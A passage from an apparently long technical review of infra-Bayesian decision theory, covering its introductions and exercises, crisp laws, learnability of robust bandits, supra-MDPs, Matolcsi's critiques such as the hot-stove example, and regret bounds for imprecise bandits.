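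| Reward if no light had appeared | Value under the guess that predicted the light | Value under the other guess | Murphy's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | The other guess |
| 1 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | The guess that predicted the light |

The neglected guess therefore governs the agent's choices when $g=0$ and hardly matters when $g=1$. Kirchner also states in a footnote that the normalising factor is the same in both cases, but here it is 0.2 for $g=0$ and 0.8 for $g=1$. Kirchner admitted to not understanding the first part of the authors' motivation for $g$ after at least two readings. The example gives readers something to picture, but a curve suggests a degree of belief, whereas the constant is an amount of reward.

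In the third approach, readers derive a-measures for themselves. Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022), in *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, lead them through the duality theorem in small steps:

1. A function that respects averages is a linear function plus a constant.
2. A continuous concave function on the real line is the lower envelope of the straight lines on or above it.
3. If the function also never decreases, never rises faster than its argument, and is at least 0 at 0, then all those lines have the same properties.
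4. The same holds when reward functions take the place of numbers.
5. The linear part of each "line" is then integration against a nonnegative measure.

Each "line" is therefore a nonnegative measure with a nonnegative constant, which is an a-measure, and taking the lowest line is Murphy's choice. The solver reaches both without assuming either. This gives the best answer to why there is a constant, since a concave function generally needs lines that do not pass through the origin. But the exercises contain no agent and no observation, so a solver can finish them without learning that the constant stands for reward in situations that did not arise.

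### Problems to solve and a prize

Diffractor made the exercises for people who wanted to prove things with the theory, and argued that they would remember more from solving problems than from "slogging through the old posts". Parker, Garrod and Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary. Readers of *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* found small errors, including a missing condition in the definition of a vector space. One reader warned that people who had never written a proof might get stuck, or believe they had proved something when they hadn't. Diffractor promised more sheets, unpolished if necessary, but LessWrong's index lists only the first.

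Parker and Garrod also made the video series *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* while Diffractor mentored them on a summer research fellowship. They posted it three weeks after the exercises, and it has 140 points on the index, more than any other introduction.

In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered 500 dollars for an explanation in the language of game theory, and he announced the result in May. Game theory is a natural choice, because a reader who knows it already has words for an adversary who moves second. For hypotheses given by credal sets, the translation is short:

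1. The agent commits to a policy $\pi$.
2. Chance picks hypothesis $i$ with its prior probability $\zeta_i$.
3. Murphy sees both and picks a distribution from the credal set $K_i(\pi)$ that the hypothesis allows for that policy.
4. The agent receives the expected reward, and Murphy receives its negative.

A game theorist would solve this from the last move backwards. Murphy picks the worst distribution in each credal set, so the agent should choose the policy with the highest average of these worst cases, weighted by the prior.

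The second step answers readers who feared the worst possible world, since Murphy can't choose the hypothesis. But the translation could mislead game theorists, who would expect the agent to be able to hide its random choices from its opponent, which the 2020 posts rule out.

*Untangling Infrabayesianism* appeared in August 2023. Lorxus described it as a first draft that might have been good enough for a minimal entry in Wentworth's contest. The 28-page text replaces most of the notation of the original posts, so Lorxus considered it an advantage not to have read them closely. Readers need some decision theory, linear algebra and topology, and a little measure theory, including why a reasonable σ-algebra can't contain every subset of the space.

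A reader asked about that last point, and the discussion that followed contained two errors. Lorxus divided the interval from 0 to 1 into classes of numbers that differ by rational amounts, and argued that no measure could be right for these classes. But each class is countable and can have measure zero, because countable additivity does not apply to a union of uncountably many sets. Lorxus and the reader then agreed on a version with numbers that differ by irrational amounts. That does not divide the interval into classes, because $\sqrt2/2$ differs by an irrational amount from both 1/4 and 1/2, which differ by a rational amount. Vitali's argument uses a set with one number from each of the original classes.

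Another reader could follow neither the original nor Lorxus's version, and guessed that the main idea was to keep a convex set of distributions, remove those that the evidence rules out, and choose the option with the best worst case. The reader suspected that this was wrong but could not tell why. The guess leaves out the prior over many such sets and, if the agent updates its beliefs as it goes, the constant. Others in the thread asked for a one-page explanation or one in very simple words. Lorxus doubted that writing one still made sense because the theory's foundations had changed so much.

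For readers with less mathematics, Lorxus recommended a companion piece from September 2023, *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*. CarolusRenniusVitellius aimed it at the level of a high-school probability class and included simple calculations with answers, but posted it "80%-baked", with some answers still blank.

### Credal sets from the start

From late 2024, the introductions focused more on learning theory. Kosoy released video lectures on the whole learning-theoretic agenda in October 2024, and an online course in learning theory followed in January 2025. The course announcement has 33 comments on LessWrong, more than any other introduction since the original.

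Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, published in five parts between May and December 2025, is the fullest written introduction so far. The first part motivates the theory with the Dutch-booking thought experiment. The second covers ordinary reinforcement learning, including regret, traps and learnability. The third reformulates those ideas using credal sets, and the fourth extends Markov decision processes by describing their transitions with credal sets. Only the fifth, on Newcomb's problem and related problems, goes beyond credal sets.

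Earlier introductions also mentioned convex sets of distributions first. On AXRP they were used to build intuition for infradistributions, and Larsen used them to state the worst-case rule but not to prove anything about learning. Gelb proves learnability theorems using only these sets, so a reader can reach the theory's main purpose without signed measures, upper completion or the duality theorem.

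This works because an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance never has to update, so it doesn't need the constants in a-measures.

A reader who stops after Gelb's fourth part therefore doesn't learn how an infra-Bayesian agent revises its beliefs in a dynamically consistent way. This matters less in practice, because real agents could not calculate the exact update anyway. The sequence also leaves out general infradistributions, their duality with concave functionals, and physicalism. Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend Gelb's sequence in place of their own, but note that theirs still contains results no other text covers.

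The change also made the material much shorter. LessWrong estimates that Gelb's five parts take 79 minutes to read and their separate proof sections another 24, compared with six and a half hours for the original posts and proofs. Much of the difference is because Gelb covers less.

Gelb uses losses to be minimised, whereas the 2020 posts use rewards to be maximised. Murphy therefore looks for the highest expected loss, the agent's rule becomes minimax, and many of the terms begin with "supra" instead of "infra". A loss of $\ell$ corresponds to a reward of $1-\ell$, so the two versions are equivalent, but a reader moving between them has to reverse every inequality.

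The latest introduction, from July 2026, is Dalrymple's *Imprecise beliefs: A tiny introduction*. Its title echoes the older theory of imprecise probability.

### Signs that readers learned

At least two people outside the original pair could work through the duality theorem, and the most direct evidence is their answers to the exercises. One reader posted answers to nearly all the problems under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, including a proof that a plane can separate a closed convex set from a point outside it. This reader also recognised the worst-case rule in the final step. Another published a complete set of solutions on a blog and invited people to look for mistakes.

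The evidence on the other introductions comes mostly from readers' own reports. The writer of a newsletter on alignment research said the first AXRP interview finally made the sequence clear enough to summarise. Another reader, who hadn't looked deeply into the project because of the mathematics, wrote that after reading *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, infradistributions felt "really intuitive" and rather like probabilities that are intervals. This comparison is a fair picture of a credal set, but it would not help a reader understand an a-measure.

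Votes suggest that Gelb's series kept more of its audience than the 2020 posts did. On LessWrong, the first part has 57 points, and the third and fourth, which contain most of the new mathematics, have 41 each. That drop is much smaller than the one after the original introduction. But the last part has only 16 points, and readers who already knew the subject could have voted for every part.

*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (2025) reports that 298 people applied to a five-week research programme but only about 15 took part. The programme started late, partly because its research guides were far harder to write than expected, even for the more technical members of the team. The organiser planned to begin next time with a reading list that included Gelb's sequence and the exercises.

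Newcomers have also gone on to do research, but it is hard to trace their work to a particular introduction. Viktoria Malyasova, the most prominent tester of the exercises, later posted work on population games, and LessWrong lists this work under infra-Bayesianism. But she had explained a related theorem on the merging of opinions several months before the exercises came out.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) came from SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. It develops Kosoy's idea that hypotheses can form a logic, in which the intersection of two convex sets means "and" and the convex hull of their union means "or". The paper examines several ways to make this precise and finds none that works. Kosoy contributed ideas and read drafts. Kosoy also mentored another newcomer, Matolcsi, and Diffractor, who invented the theory with Kosoy, mentored Parker and Garrod.

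A team of newcomers built a working infra-Bayesian agent in 2026, after Gelb had finished the sequence. The newer introductions may have helped, but the timing doesn't show how the team learned the theory.

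## Learning partial hypotheses in the simplified setting, 2023 to 2025

Matolcsi published his critical review on the same day as *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which examines what one can prove about infra-Bayesian learners. Like Gelb's later sequence, *Performance guarantees* needs only credal sets.

### Crisp laws

A *crisp law* $\Lambda$ is a belief function that assigns a credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ to every policy $\pi$. Gelb builds this set from a collection $E$ of environments, by taking the distributions $\mu^\pi$ for all $\mu$ in $E$ and adding their averages and limits. A single environment also counts as a law. The value of a policy under a law is its lower expectation,

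$$V_\Lambda(\pi)=\min_{P\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[U_\gamma],$$

and its regret is the shortfall from the best value that any policy has under the same law:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda,\gamma)=\max_{\pi'}V_\Lambda(\pi')-V_\Lambda(\pi).$$

Learnability is defined as before, with laws in place of environments. Heaven and hell are still unlearnable, since each is a law.

Several laws can be true at once. If an arm always gives a reward of 0.8, then "the reward is at least 0.5" and "the reward is at least 0.7" are both true. An agent with low regret under every law in its class therefore gets nearly as much reward as the most favourable true law guarantees. It may get more, but the theory does not guarantee that.

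An infra-Bayes-optimal policy for a prior $\zeta$ over laws maximises the average $\sum_i\zeta(\Lambda_i)V_{\Lambda_i}(\pi)$. Gelb's *Proof Section to An Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* shows that, as in the classical theory, such policies learn any learnable countable class if the prior gives every law in the class positive probability.

### Robust bandits are learnable

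In a robust bandit, which Matolcsi calls an infra-bandit, each arm has a credal set of distributions over outcomes, and Murphy picks one from the pulled arm's set in every round. In Matolcsi's example, arm X gives observation 1 with a probability between 17% and 31%, while arm Y is only known to give observations 2 and 3 with equal probability. Suppose observation 1 is worth 0 and the others are worth 1. Arm X then guarantees an expected reward of 0.69, while arm Y guarantees only 0, because Murphy can make observation 1 certain and still satisfy arm Y's constraint by giving observations 2 and 3 probability zero.

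Murphy knows the agent's whole policy and can give high rewards for a while to mislead it, but an agent that follows a simple rule still learns. On rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the agent explores by pulling the arms in turn. On every other round it pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. Let $v$ be the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees, and let $a^*$ be an arm that guarantees it.

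1. Exploration makes the learner pull $a^*$ again and again. Each pull has an expected reward of at least $v$, whatever happened before. By a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows for dependence on the past, the average for $a^*$ very probably stays above $v-\varepsilon$ from some round on.
2. After that round, any arm the learner pulls without exploring has an average of at least $v-\varepsilon$. Otherwise it would have pulled $a^*$.
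3. Each arm has therefore paid at least $v-\varepsilon$ per pull up to the last time the learner chose it for its average. The learner has explored only about $\sqrt t$ times by round $t$, so its total reward is at least $(v-\varepsilon)t$ minus an amount that grows more slowly than $t$.

Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, average regret vanishes. The rule does not depend on the list of hypotheses, so it learns every class of robust bandits with the same finite set of arms.

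The proof also shows that Murphy must first give the learner extra reward in order to deceive it. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and Murphy can choose any reward from 0 to 1 for the other. If the second arm gives 1 for a hundred rounds and then 0, its average takes another hundred rounds to fall to 0.5. The learner then leaves that arm, having earned an average of 0.5 a round, which is all that the law guaranteed.

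### Laws with hidden states

Most laws of interest involve a world that changes. A *crisp infra-POMDP* (POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process) has a set of states $S$, an initial state, a function that gives the observation in each state, and a rule that gives, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a credal set $T(s,a)$ of distributions over the next state. The agent sees the observations but not the states. At each step Murphy picks a distribution from $T(s,a)$, and this choice can depend on everything that has happened.

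Matolcsi calls such a law *communicating* if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that gets from one to the other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does. He reports Kosoy's theorem that any class of communicating crisp infra-POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable, without giving the proof.

A simpler case, with finitely many laws and a world that resets after every episode, shows why something like this should hold. Kosoy has pointed out that the agent can then treat each law as a bandit arm and pull it by following that law's best policy for one episode. The arm for a true law earns at least what the law guarantees, so the argument for robust bandits applies. In a communicating law the agent has no resets, but it can undo its own mistakes.

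A countable class of laws is learnable if each of its finite subsets is. With the laws listed in order, there is for each $n$ a family of policies that learns the first $n$. For a given $\gamma$, the policy comes from the family with the largest $n$ whose regret is below $1/n$ under all of its $n$ laws. (If there is no largest $n$, it can be capped at any bound that grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.) This $n$ grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the regret under every law on the list goes to zero.

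### Gelb's supra-decision processes

In *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* (2025), Gelb studies the same kind of model, starting with the case where the agent sees the state, called a *supra-MDP*. The main example is a tiger population that a conservation group can either manage or leave alone each year. With management, the yearly probability of extinction is 0.06. Without it, the probability may be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.2, depending on how well the tigers' habitats are connected, which nobody can measure well.

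If the number of steps is finite, one can find the best policy by working backwards. Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$. The value of being in $s$ at step $n$ is

$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{\theta\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\theta(s')\,V_{n+1}(s')\Big].$$

The formula in Gelb's post omits the term for the current step. Suppose a year with tigers is worth 1, management costs 0.1, and the plan covers two years. Management brings no benefit in the last year, so the group does nothing then. In the first year, management is worth 0.9 + 0.94 = 1.84, and doing nothing is worth 1 + 0.8 = 1.80 in the worst case. The group therefore manages the population, although doing nothing would be worth 1.92 if the extinction probability were 0.08.

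The calculation is fast whenever the minimum over each credal set is easy to find, for instance when the set has few corners. Appel and Kosoy proved that for an infinite horizon with discounting and finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Switching to the policy that is best from the current state never lowers the value, and repeating the switch gives a policy that does not depend on the past.

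Backward calculation works because Murphy chooses afresh each year. This makes the law rectangular, and no amount of data narrows its range of 0.08 to 0.2. The group can discover that its tigers are well connected only if its class also contains a law with a narrower range. The learnability theorem does not cover this example because extinction is a trap, but a group that already knows the law can plan with it.

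Supra-MDPs can also simplify a large ordinary model. Suppose the true process has three states: extinct, surviving with good connections, and surviving with poor ones. If we merge the last two, the merged state gets, for each action, the credal set generated by the transition probabilities of the two original states. If doing nothing leads to extinction with probability 0.08 from one and 0.2 from the other, the merged state's extinction probability under that action ranges from 0.08 to 0.2. The simplified law is true if the original model is, so any guarantee that follows from it also holds in the original, provided the reward doesn't depend on the difference between the merged states.

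Gelb also describes a supra-MDP as a zero-sum game in which Murphy controls the transitions, so regret bounds for such games carry over.

When the agent cannot see the state, the models are as general as crisp laws. A law can be turned into a supra-POMDP whose hidden state consists of an environment and the history so far. Murphy picks the environment at the start, and the environment then runs as usual. This construction generally needs infinitely many states, so Kosoy's theorem does not show that every class of crisp laws is learnable.

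### Sequences that no hypothesis predicts

Matolcsi asked whether such an agent behaves sensibly in an environment that its hypotheses do not fully describe. His classical learner, whose hypothesis class contained only bandits, could play a bad action for as long as its observations alternated. Adding a little noise to the environment does not prevent this, because the learner could also play the bad action on every sequence that nearly alternates and still have low regret in every bandit.

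A larger class removes that failure but leaves others. A process with two states produces the alternating sequence, so a learner with low regret in every finite-state process cannot fail on it. But such a learner can fail on the sequence whose $n$th bit is 1 if $n$ is square-free (no square greater than 1 divides it) and 0 otherwise, which begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The rule is simple, but every finite-state process assigns a vanishing probability to long stretches of this sequence, so failing on it adds almost nothing to the learner's regret.

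To see whether laws do better, suppose observation 0 is worth 10 points and observation 1 is worth nothing. The good action adds 1 point, the bad action adds none, and neither affects the observations. An agent plays the good action except on one particular sequence of observations, where it always plays the bad one. Under a given law, Murphy can either show as many 1s as the law permits or show that sequence, which makes the agent play the bad action.

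| What the law says | Sequence on which the agent fails | Reward per round if Murphy shows as many 1s as possible | Reward per round if Murphy triggers the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the bits | Alternating | 1 | 5 |
| Nothing about the bits | Square-free | 1 | 3.92 |
| Every fourth and ninth bit is 0 | Square-free | 4.33 | 3.92 |

In the first two rows Murphy has no reason to trigger the failure, because doing so would give the agent too many good observations. The failure therefore leaves the worst case unchanged, and an agent with low regret may still have it. Matolcsi finds the same for robust bandits in general, though his argument needs laws that limit the observations equally under both actions. If a law keeps the probability of a 1 below 99%, the alternating pattern soon breaks. If the law allows 99% or more, Murphy does better by showing 1s.

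The law in the last row requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9, which is a third of all positions, and lets Murphy choose the rest. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free, so the square-free sequence has only slightly fewer 1s than the law permits. The good observations that the law doesn't explain are worth 0.59 points a round, while the failure loses the agent 1 point. Murphy would therefore trigger the failure, so an agent with low regret under this law cannot have it.

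An ordinary hypothesis could also fix those bits at 0, but it would have to assign probabilities to the other bits, which would again make the exact sequence vanishingly unlikely. The law, by contrast, lets Murphy produce the sequence with certainty.

A law needs more detail when the good action adds less. If the good action added only half a point, the law about fourth and ninth bits would not rule out the failure, since 0.5 is less than 0.59. Requiring every twenty-fifth bit to be 0 as well would reduce the unexplained luck to 0.32 and rule it out, but the pattern would then repeat every 900 steps instead of every 36. Matolcsi thinks the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is a class of laws small enough for an agent to use, yet detailed enough that some law comes this close to any environment the agent will meet. Nobody had shown that such a class exists.

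### Promises in Morse code

Choosing the best policy for a prior is a stricter requirement than low regret, but it does not prevent every failure either. For example, the observations might spell out, in Morse code, a promise that if the agent plays the bad action until round $10^n$, it will then see $10^n$ good observations. When the good observations do not come, the next message contains an apology and the same offer for $n+1$.

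Under a contrived prior, the agent gives each promise a probability of at least 1/2, because no other hypothesis makes such messages likely. At round $t$ it weighs a loss of 1 point now against a gain of 10 at about round $10t$. It complies as long as $\tfrac12\times 10\,\gamma^{9t}>1$, which holds until about round $0.18/(1-\gamma)$, or nearly 1,800 rounds for $\gamma=0.9999$. Those rounds carry about 16% of the total weight of its rewards even as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the regret does not go to zero. No hypothesis here contains a trap, since every promise comes due after a finite time.

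An infra-Bayesian agent can fall for the same messages. Suppose its prior favours laws that force Murphy to send such promises and keep them, and its other laws don't involve messages. Under those other laws, Murphy could spell out Morse code only by controlling the bits, and would have used that control to show bad observations instead. So when the agent sees a message, it concludes that Murphy must be bound by a promise, and plays the bad action.

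Both failures depend on a strange prior, and a prior that favours simple hypotheses might avoid them. Solomonoff induction weights all computable hypotheses by their simplicity. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that a normalised version of it learns that every second bit is 0, even if no computer could generate the bits in between. This weakens a standard example in favour of infra-Bayesianism, because an idealised Bayesian also finds the pattern. But the result covers only prediction, and no computer can run Solomonoff induction. The 2011 paper left open whether the method also learns that every second bit is 0 with probability 80%.

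### The hot stove

Infra-Bayesianism was supposed to let an agent learn one regularity and act on it without understanding everything else. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and that expects Murphy to choose the worst outcome wherever it has no model. Rain does not surprise this agent. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin are together worth more to it than an unburnt hand, so Murphy can't have provided them just to get it burnt. None of the agent's laws accounts for what has happened, so it has no reason left to avoid touching the stove.

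A regret bound guarantees a total reward. If the agent has already earned more than that through unexplained luck, it can waste the surplus without breaking the guarantee. The agent can fail on the alternating and square-free sequences for the same reason. Matolcsi concedes that the story is somewhat unfair, because the problem disappears if some law explains most of the good luck.

One proposed repair is to add laws, for many values of $c$, under which the stove always burns and everything else brings an average reward of at least $c$. The period for the average is difficult to specify. A law might require at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds, but an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations eventually violates every law of this kind.

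Averaging over the agent's whole life would make the law depend on $\gamma$, and a learnable law cannot depend on $\gamma$. Matolcsi illustrates this with the law that a stove can burn you at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ times, after which it turns things to gold. An agent's effective lifespan is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, so testing this law would take half its life, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. If the limit were fixed at 10,000 burns, the fraction of its life spent testing would become negligible as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

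Kosoy replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring. It is testing hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good, and no agent can learn without such tests. Kosoy compared this to early chemists, whose experiments must have looked just as foolish but led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring and had been burnt many times. He found it odd that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that the agent would avoid the stove.

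Kosoy agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule this out, but expected natural algorithms to behave better. An algorithm like UCB picks a hypothesis that fits the data and follows the best policy under that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if doing so were optimal under some plausible hypothesis. This is reassuring about particular algorithms, but it doesn't answer Matolcsi's objection, which was to the regret bound itself.

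Kosoy then proposed a stronger guarantee, that the agent converges to a *robustly optimal* policy for the true law. A policy is robustly optimal for a law if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when the law includes a little noise. Kosoy soon withdrew the proposal because two laws can both be true without any policy being optimal for both.

In her example, observation $p$ is worth 1 and $q$ is worth 0, and action $a$ adds 0.1 while $b$ adds nothing. Under a law that imposes no constraints, Murphy always shows $q$, so playing $b$ after seeing $p$ and $a$ after seeing $q$ is as good as always playing $a$. Noise would make $p$ appear occasionally, so only always playing $a$ would be robustly optimal. But the policy that plays $b$ after $p$ is robustly optimal under a more specific law in which playing $b$ helps bring about $p$.

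She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be able to learn that the stove always burns. Touching it could always have an undiscovered benefit, so the agent has to keep checking occasionally. Only an agent with a perfect model of its environment could stop checking, and such an agent would never be surprised by good luck.

### Is worst-case reasoning too pessimistic?

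The hot stove problem concerns good luck, but readers more often object that an agent that expects the worst will be too timid to achieve much. Kosoy answers that the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. Suppose a safe arm always pays 0.5, and a second arm in fact always pays 0.8. Under a law that lets the second arm pay anything from 0 to 1, the agent is guaranteed only 0.5. If its hypothesis class also contains the law that the second arm pays at least 0.7, the agent must earn nearly 0.7 to have low regret under that law. Kosoy compares this to logic, because the agent assumes the worst world consistent with what it knows and so counts only on gains it could prove.

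Kosoy rejects planning for an average case because it would bring back the dogmatic belief that the world is easy to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent needs to assume only that the world has some simple properties it can exploit.

One reader asked why an agent should assign probabilities to laws if the truth is outside its hypothesis class. Kosoy replied that the class probably contains a simplified version of the truth, as the merged tiger model is a true simplification of a finer one. One could start with a prior over detailed hypotheses that no agent could compute with, and replace each hypothesis with a simpler law that it implies.

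This answer is only as good as the laws in the class. If the most informative true law is vague, the agent stays pessimistic about everything that law leaves open. Matolcsi concluded that infra-Bayesianism was better suited than classical theory to proving guarantees in general environments, but that the guarantees proved so far were weak. He doubted that anyone could say precisely which classes were both detailed enough and realistic for an agent smaller than its environment.

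Kosoy thinks it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and practical to compute with. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation fails to qualify only because some problems are hard on average for every fast algorithm. In deep learning, simple algorithms can also succeed across many domains, and Kosoy expects the mathematical explanation to involve such a prior.

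## Regret bounds for robust bandits and robust decision making, 2024 to 2025

A learner that explores on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on eventually learns any robust bandit with finitely many arms, but the proof does not show how quickly. In 2024 and 2025, Kosoy and Appel proved bounds on how quickly robust bandits can be learned, including some with infinitely many arms.

### The game and its regret

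Before play begins, Murphy picks a law $h^*$ from a class $\mathcal H$ that the learner knows. As Kosoy and Pathak set out the game, each round $t$ then has four steps:

1. The learner pulls an arm $x_t$.
2. Murphy picks a distribution $P_t$ from the credal set $h^*(x_t)$.
3. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ that comes from $P_t$.
4. The learner receives the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$, where $r$ is a known function.

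Murphy can take the whole past into account and can pick a different distribution each time the learner pulls the same arm. The value that the true law guarantees, and the learner's regret, are

$$V^*=\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],\qquad R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t).$$

The regret is negative if Murphy is generous and the learner earns more than the guarantee.

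Adversarial bandits use a more demanding standard, the best single arm in hindsight. Suppose there are a million arms, of which one pays 1 and the rest pay 0.5. In a thousand rounds a learner has at most a 0.1% chance of finding the best arm, so its regret in hindsight is nearly 0.5 a round. If the law guarantees only that every arm pays at least 0.5, the learner's robust regret is zero. But if $\mathcal H$ also contains, for each arm, the law that this arm pays 1, one of those laws is true, and the robust regret under that law is also nearly 0.5 a round.

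With $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1, any bound on regret against the best arm in hindsight also bounds robust regret. Murphy's replies to the possible arms form a row of rewards, one for each arm, fixed before the learner's random draw. The arm with the best guarantee would earn at least $V^*$ in expectation from every such row. Exp3's bound of $\sqrt{2KT\log K}$ therefore applies to robust regret, however vague the laws are, and robust bandits need a new theory only when there are too many arms to try.

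Adversarial theory can handle infinitely many arms if the reward in each round is a linear function of the arm. Murphy's responses need not be linear in this way. Kosoy instead put the linear structure into the laws, so Murphy can still respond arbitrarily within them.

### Laws made of linear equations

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) began as Kosoy's master's thesis, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a version in July 2025. It describes each law by a vector $z$ of unknown parameters. For arm $x$, the law allows every distribution $\mu$ that satisfies

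$$F(x,z,\mu)=0,$$

where $F$ is linear in $z$ and linear in $\mu$. For example, suppose that each arm is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, that an outcome is a pair $(y_1,y_2)$, and that the law fixes the average of $y_1$ at $\theta x$. Pulling any arm other than 0 gives information about $\theta$, and therefore about all the other arms. The law says nothing about $y_2$. An equation can also fix a conditional probability, such as the chance of rain on cloudy days, without fixing how often it is cloudy.

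Ordinary linear bandits are the special case in which the outcome is the reward itself and the law fixes its average at $\theta\cdot x$, so Murphy has no influence on the expected reward.

### When a small error is costly

In general, the guaranteed reward depends on both the equations and the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcome is a point in the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the reward is $y_1+y_2/2$. If the law fixes the average of $y_1$ at 0.6, Murphy can choose any average $y_2$ from −0.8 to 0.8. The worst choice is −0.8, so the guaranteed reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

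If the average of $y_1$ is 1 instead, the line $y_1=1$ touches the disc only at $(1,0)$, so Murphy has no choice and the guaranteed reward is 1. But at $y_1=0.99$, Murphy can already move $y_2$ to about −0.14.

| Average of $y_1$ | Range of $y_2$ | Guaranteed reward | Drop if $y_1$ is 0.01 lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.081 |

Better data also help less near the point of contact. Reducing the error in $y_1$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the drop in the first row 100 times smaller, but the drop in the second row only about 11 times smaller.

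*Transversality* is the requirement that the equations stay away from such tangency. Let $D$ be the set of possible outcomes and $K$ the part of it that satisfies the equations. For some constant $\sigma>0$, every point $p$ that satisfies the equations but lies outside $D$ must have

$$\mathrm{dist}(p,D)\ \ge\ \sigma\,\mathrm{dist}(p,K).$$

So a point that satisfies the equations and is nearly possible must be close to a possible point that satisfies them. For the line $y_1=c$ and the disc, the largest such $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, the sine of the angle at which the line crosses the circle. It is 0.8 at $c=0.6$, about 0.14 at $c=0.99$, and 0 at $c=1$.

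### The algorithm and its bound

Murphy can change distributions from round to round, so there may be no fixed average outcome for a learner to estimate. But every choice for a given arm has an average in the same convex set, and so the average over many pulls of that arm also lies in the set, apart from random noise. Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (an imprecise version of UCB), exploits this:

1. It keeps the set of laws that the data have not ruled out.
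2. From this set it picks the law with the highest guaranteed reward, and an arm that achieves this guarantee.
3. It pulls that arm again and again, and tracks the average outcome.
4. When the average contradicts some of the remaining laws by more than noise could explain, it discards them and returns to the second step.

The true law very probably stays in the set, so the law that the algorithm picks implies an average reward of at least $V^*$. As long as the average outcome stays close to what this law allows, the average reward stays close to that implied value. After $n$ pulls the noise is about $1/\sqrt n$, and transversality limits the resulting shortfall in average reward to a multiple of that, so a run of $n$ pulls adds regret of order $\sqrt n$. Over $m$ runs the total is at most of order $\sqrt{mT}$, and $m$ grows only logarithmically with $T$ because each new run starts with a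 substantially smaller set of laws.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Appel and Kosoy state the resulting bound, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$Z^2\left(\frac1\sigma+1\right)R\,\sqrt{WT}.$$

- $Z$ is the number of parameters in a law.
- $W$ is the number of equations.
- $\sigma$ is the transversality constant.
- $R$ resembles the condition number of a matrix. It is large when an outcome can nearly satisfy the equations and still be far from any that satisfies them exactly.

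The numbers of arms and outcomes don't appear in the bound. The theory of ordinary linear bandits has no counterpart to $\sigma$ or $R$. In the disc, moving from $y_1=0.6$ to $y_1=0.99$ raises the factor $1/\sigma+1$ from 2.25 to about 8. Laws that fix only conditional probabilities have favourable values of both $\sigma$ and $R$.

Kosoy also proved lower bounds for some special cases. For the class as a whole, Kosoy and Pathak point out that Murphy can always behave like an ordinary linear bandit, so the lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ for linear bandits with $d$ features also applies. The upper bound's dependence on $T$ is the best possible, but the factor $Z^2$ left room for improvement.

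### A robust decision-estimation coefficient

In a paper at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, Appel and Kosoy treated a much wider range of problems, in which a decision can be a whole policy and an observation a whole episode. One example is a robot that works among people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but people may react to its past behaviour in ways that only a set of distributions can cover.

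Their theory adapts the decision-estimation coefficient of Foster and colleagues, which weighs the regret of a decision against the information it brings. A law $M$ now assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to each decision $a$. Let $f^M(a)$ be the reward it guarantees for $a$, and $V_M$ the highest such guarantee. For an estimate $\overline M$ of how the world will respond, the robust coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\lambda(\mathcal H,\overline M)=\min_p\max_{M\in\mathcal H}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\Big[V_M-f^{\overline M}(a)-\lambda\,D_H^2\big(\overline M(a)\to M(a)\big)\Big].$$

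The arrow marks a distance that depends on direction. It measures how far a distribution in $\overline M(a)$ can be from the nearest one in $M(a)$. Suppose the estimate gives heads a probability of 0.5. Its distance to the law "between 0.4 and 0.6" is zero, because that law lets Murphy choose 0.5. Its distance to the law "between 0.7 and 0.9" is positive, so tosses that fit the estimate are evidence against that law.

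The reward term also differs from the classical one. The classical coefficient uses the reward that $M$ predicts for the decision, but a robust law predicts only a minimum reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore use the reward under the estimate, and rely on the estimation method to keep it close to the reward the learner actually receives.

A second coefficient, which they call *fuzzy*, uses the best weight $\lambda$ for an estimation error of size $\varepsilon$:

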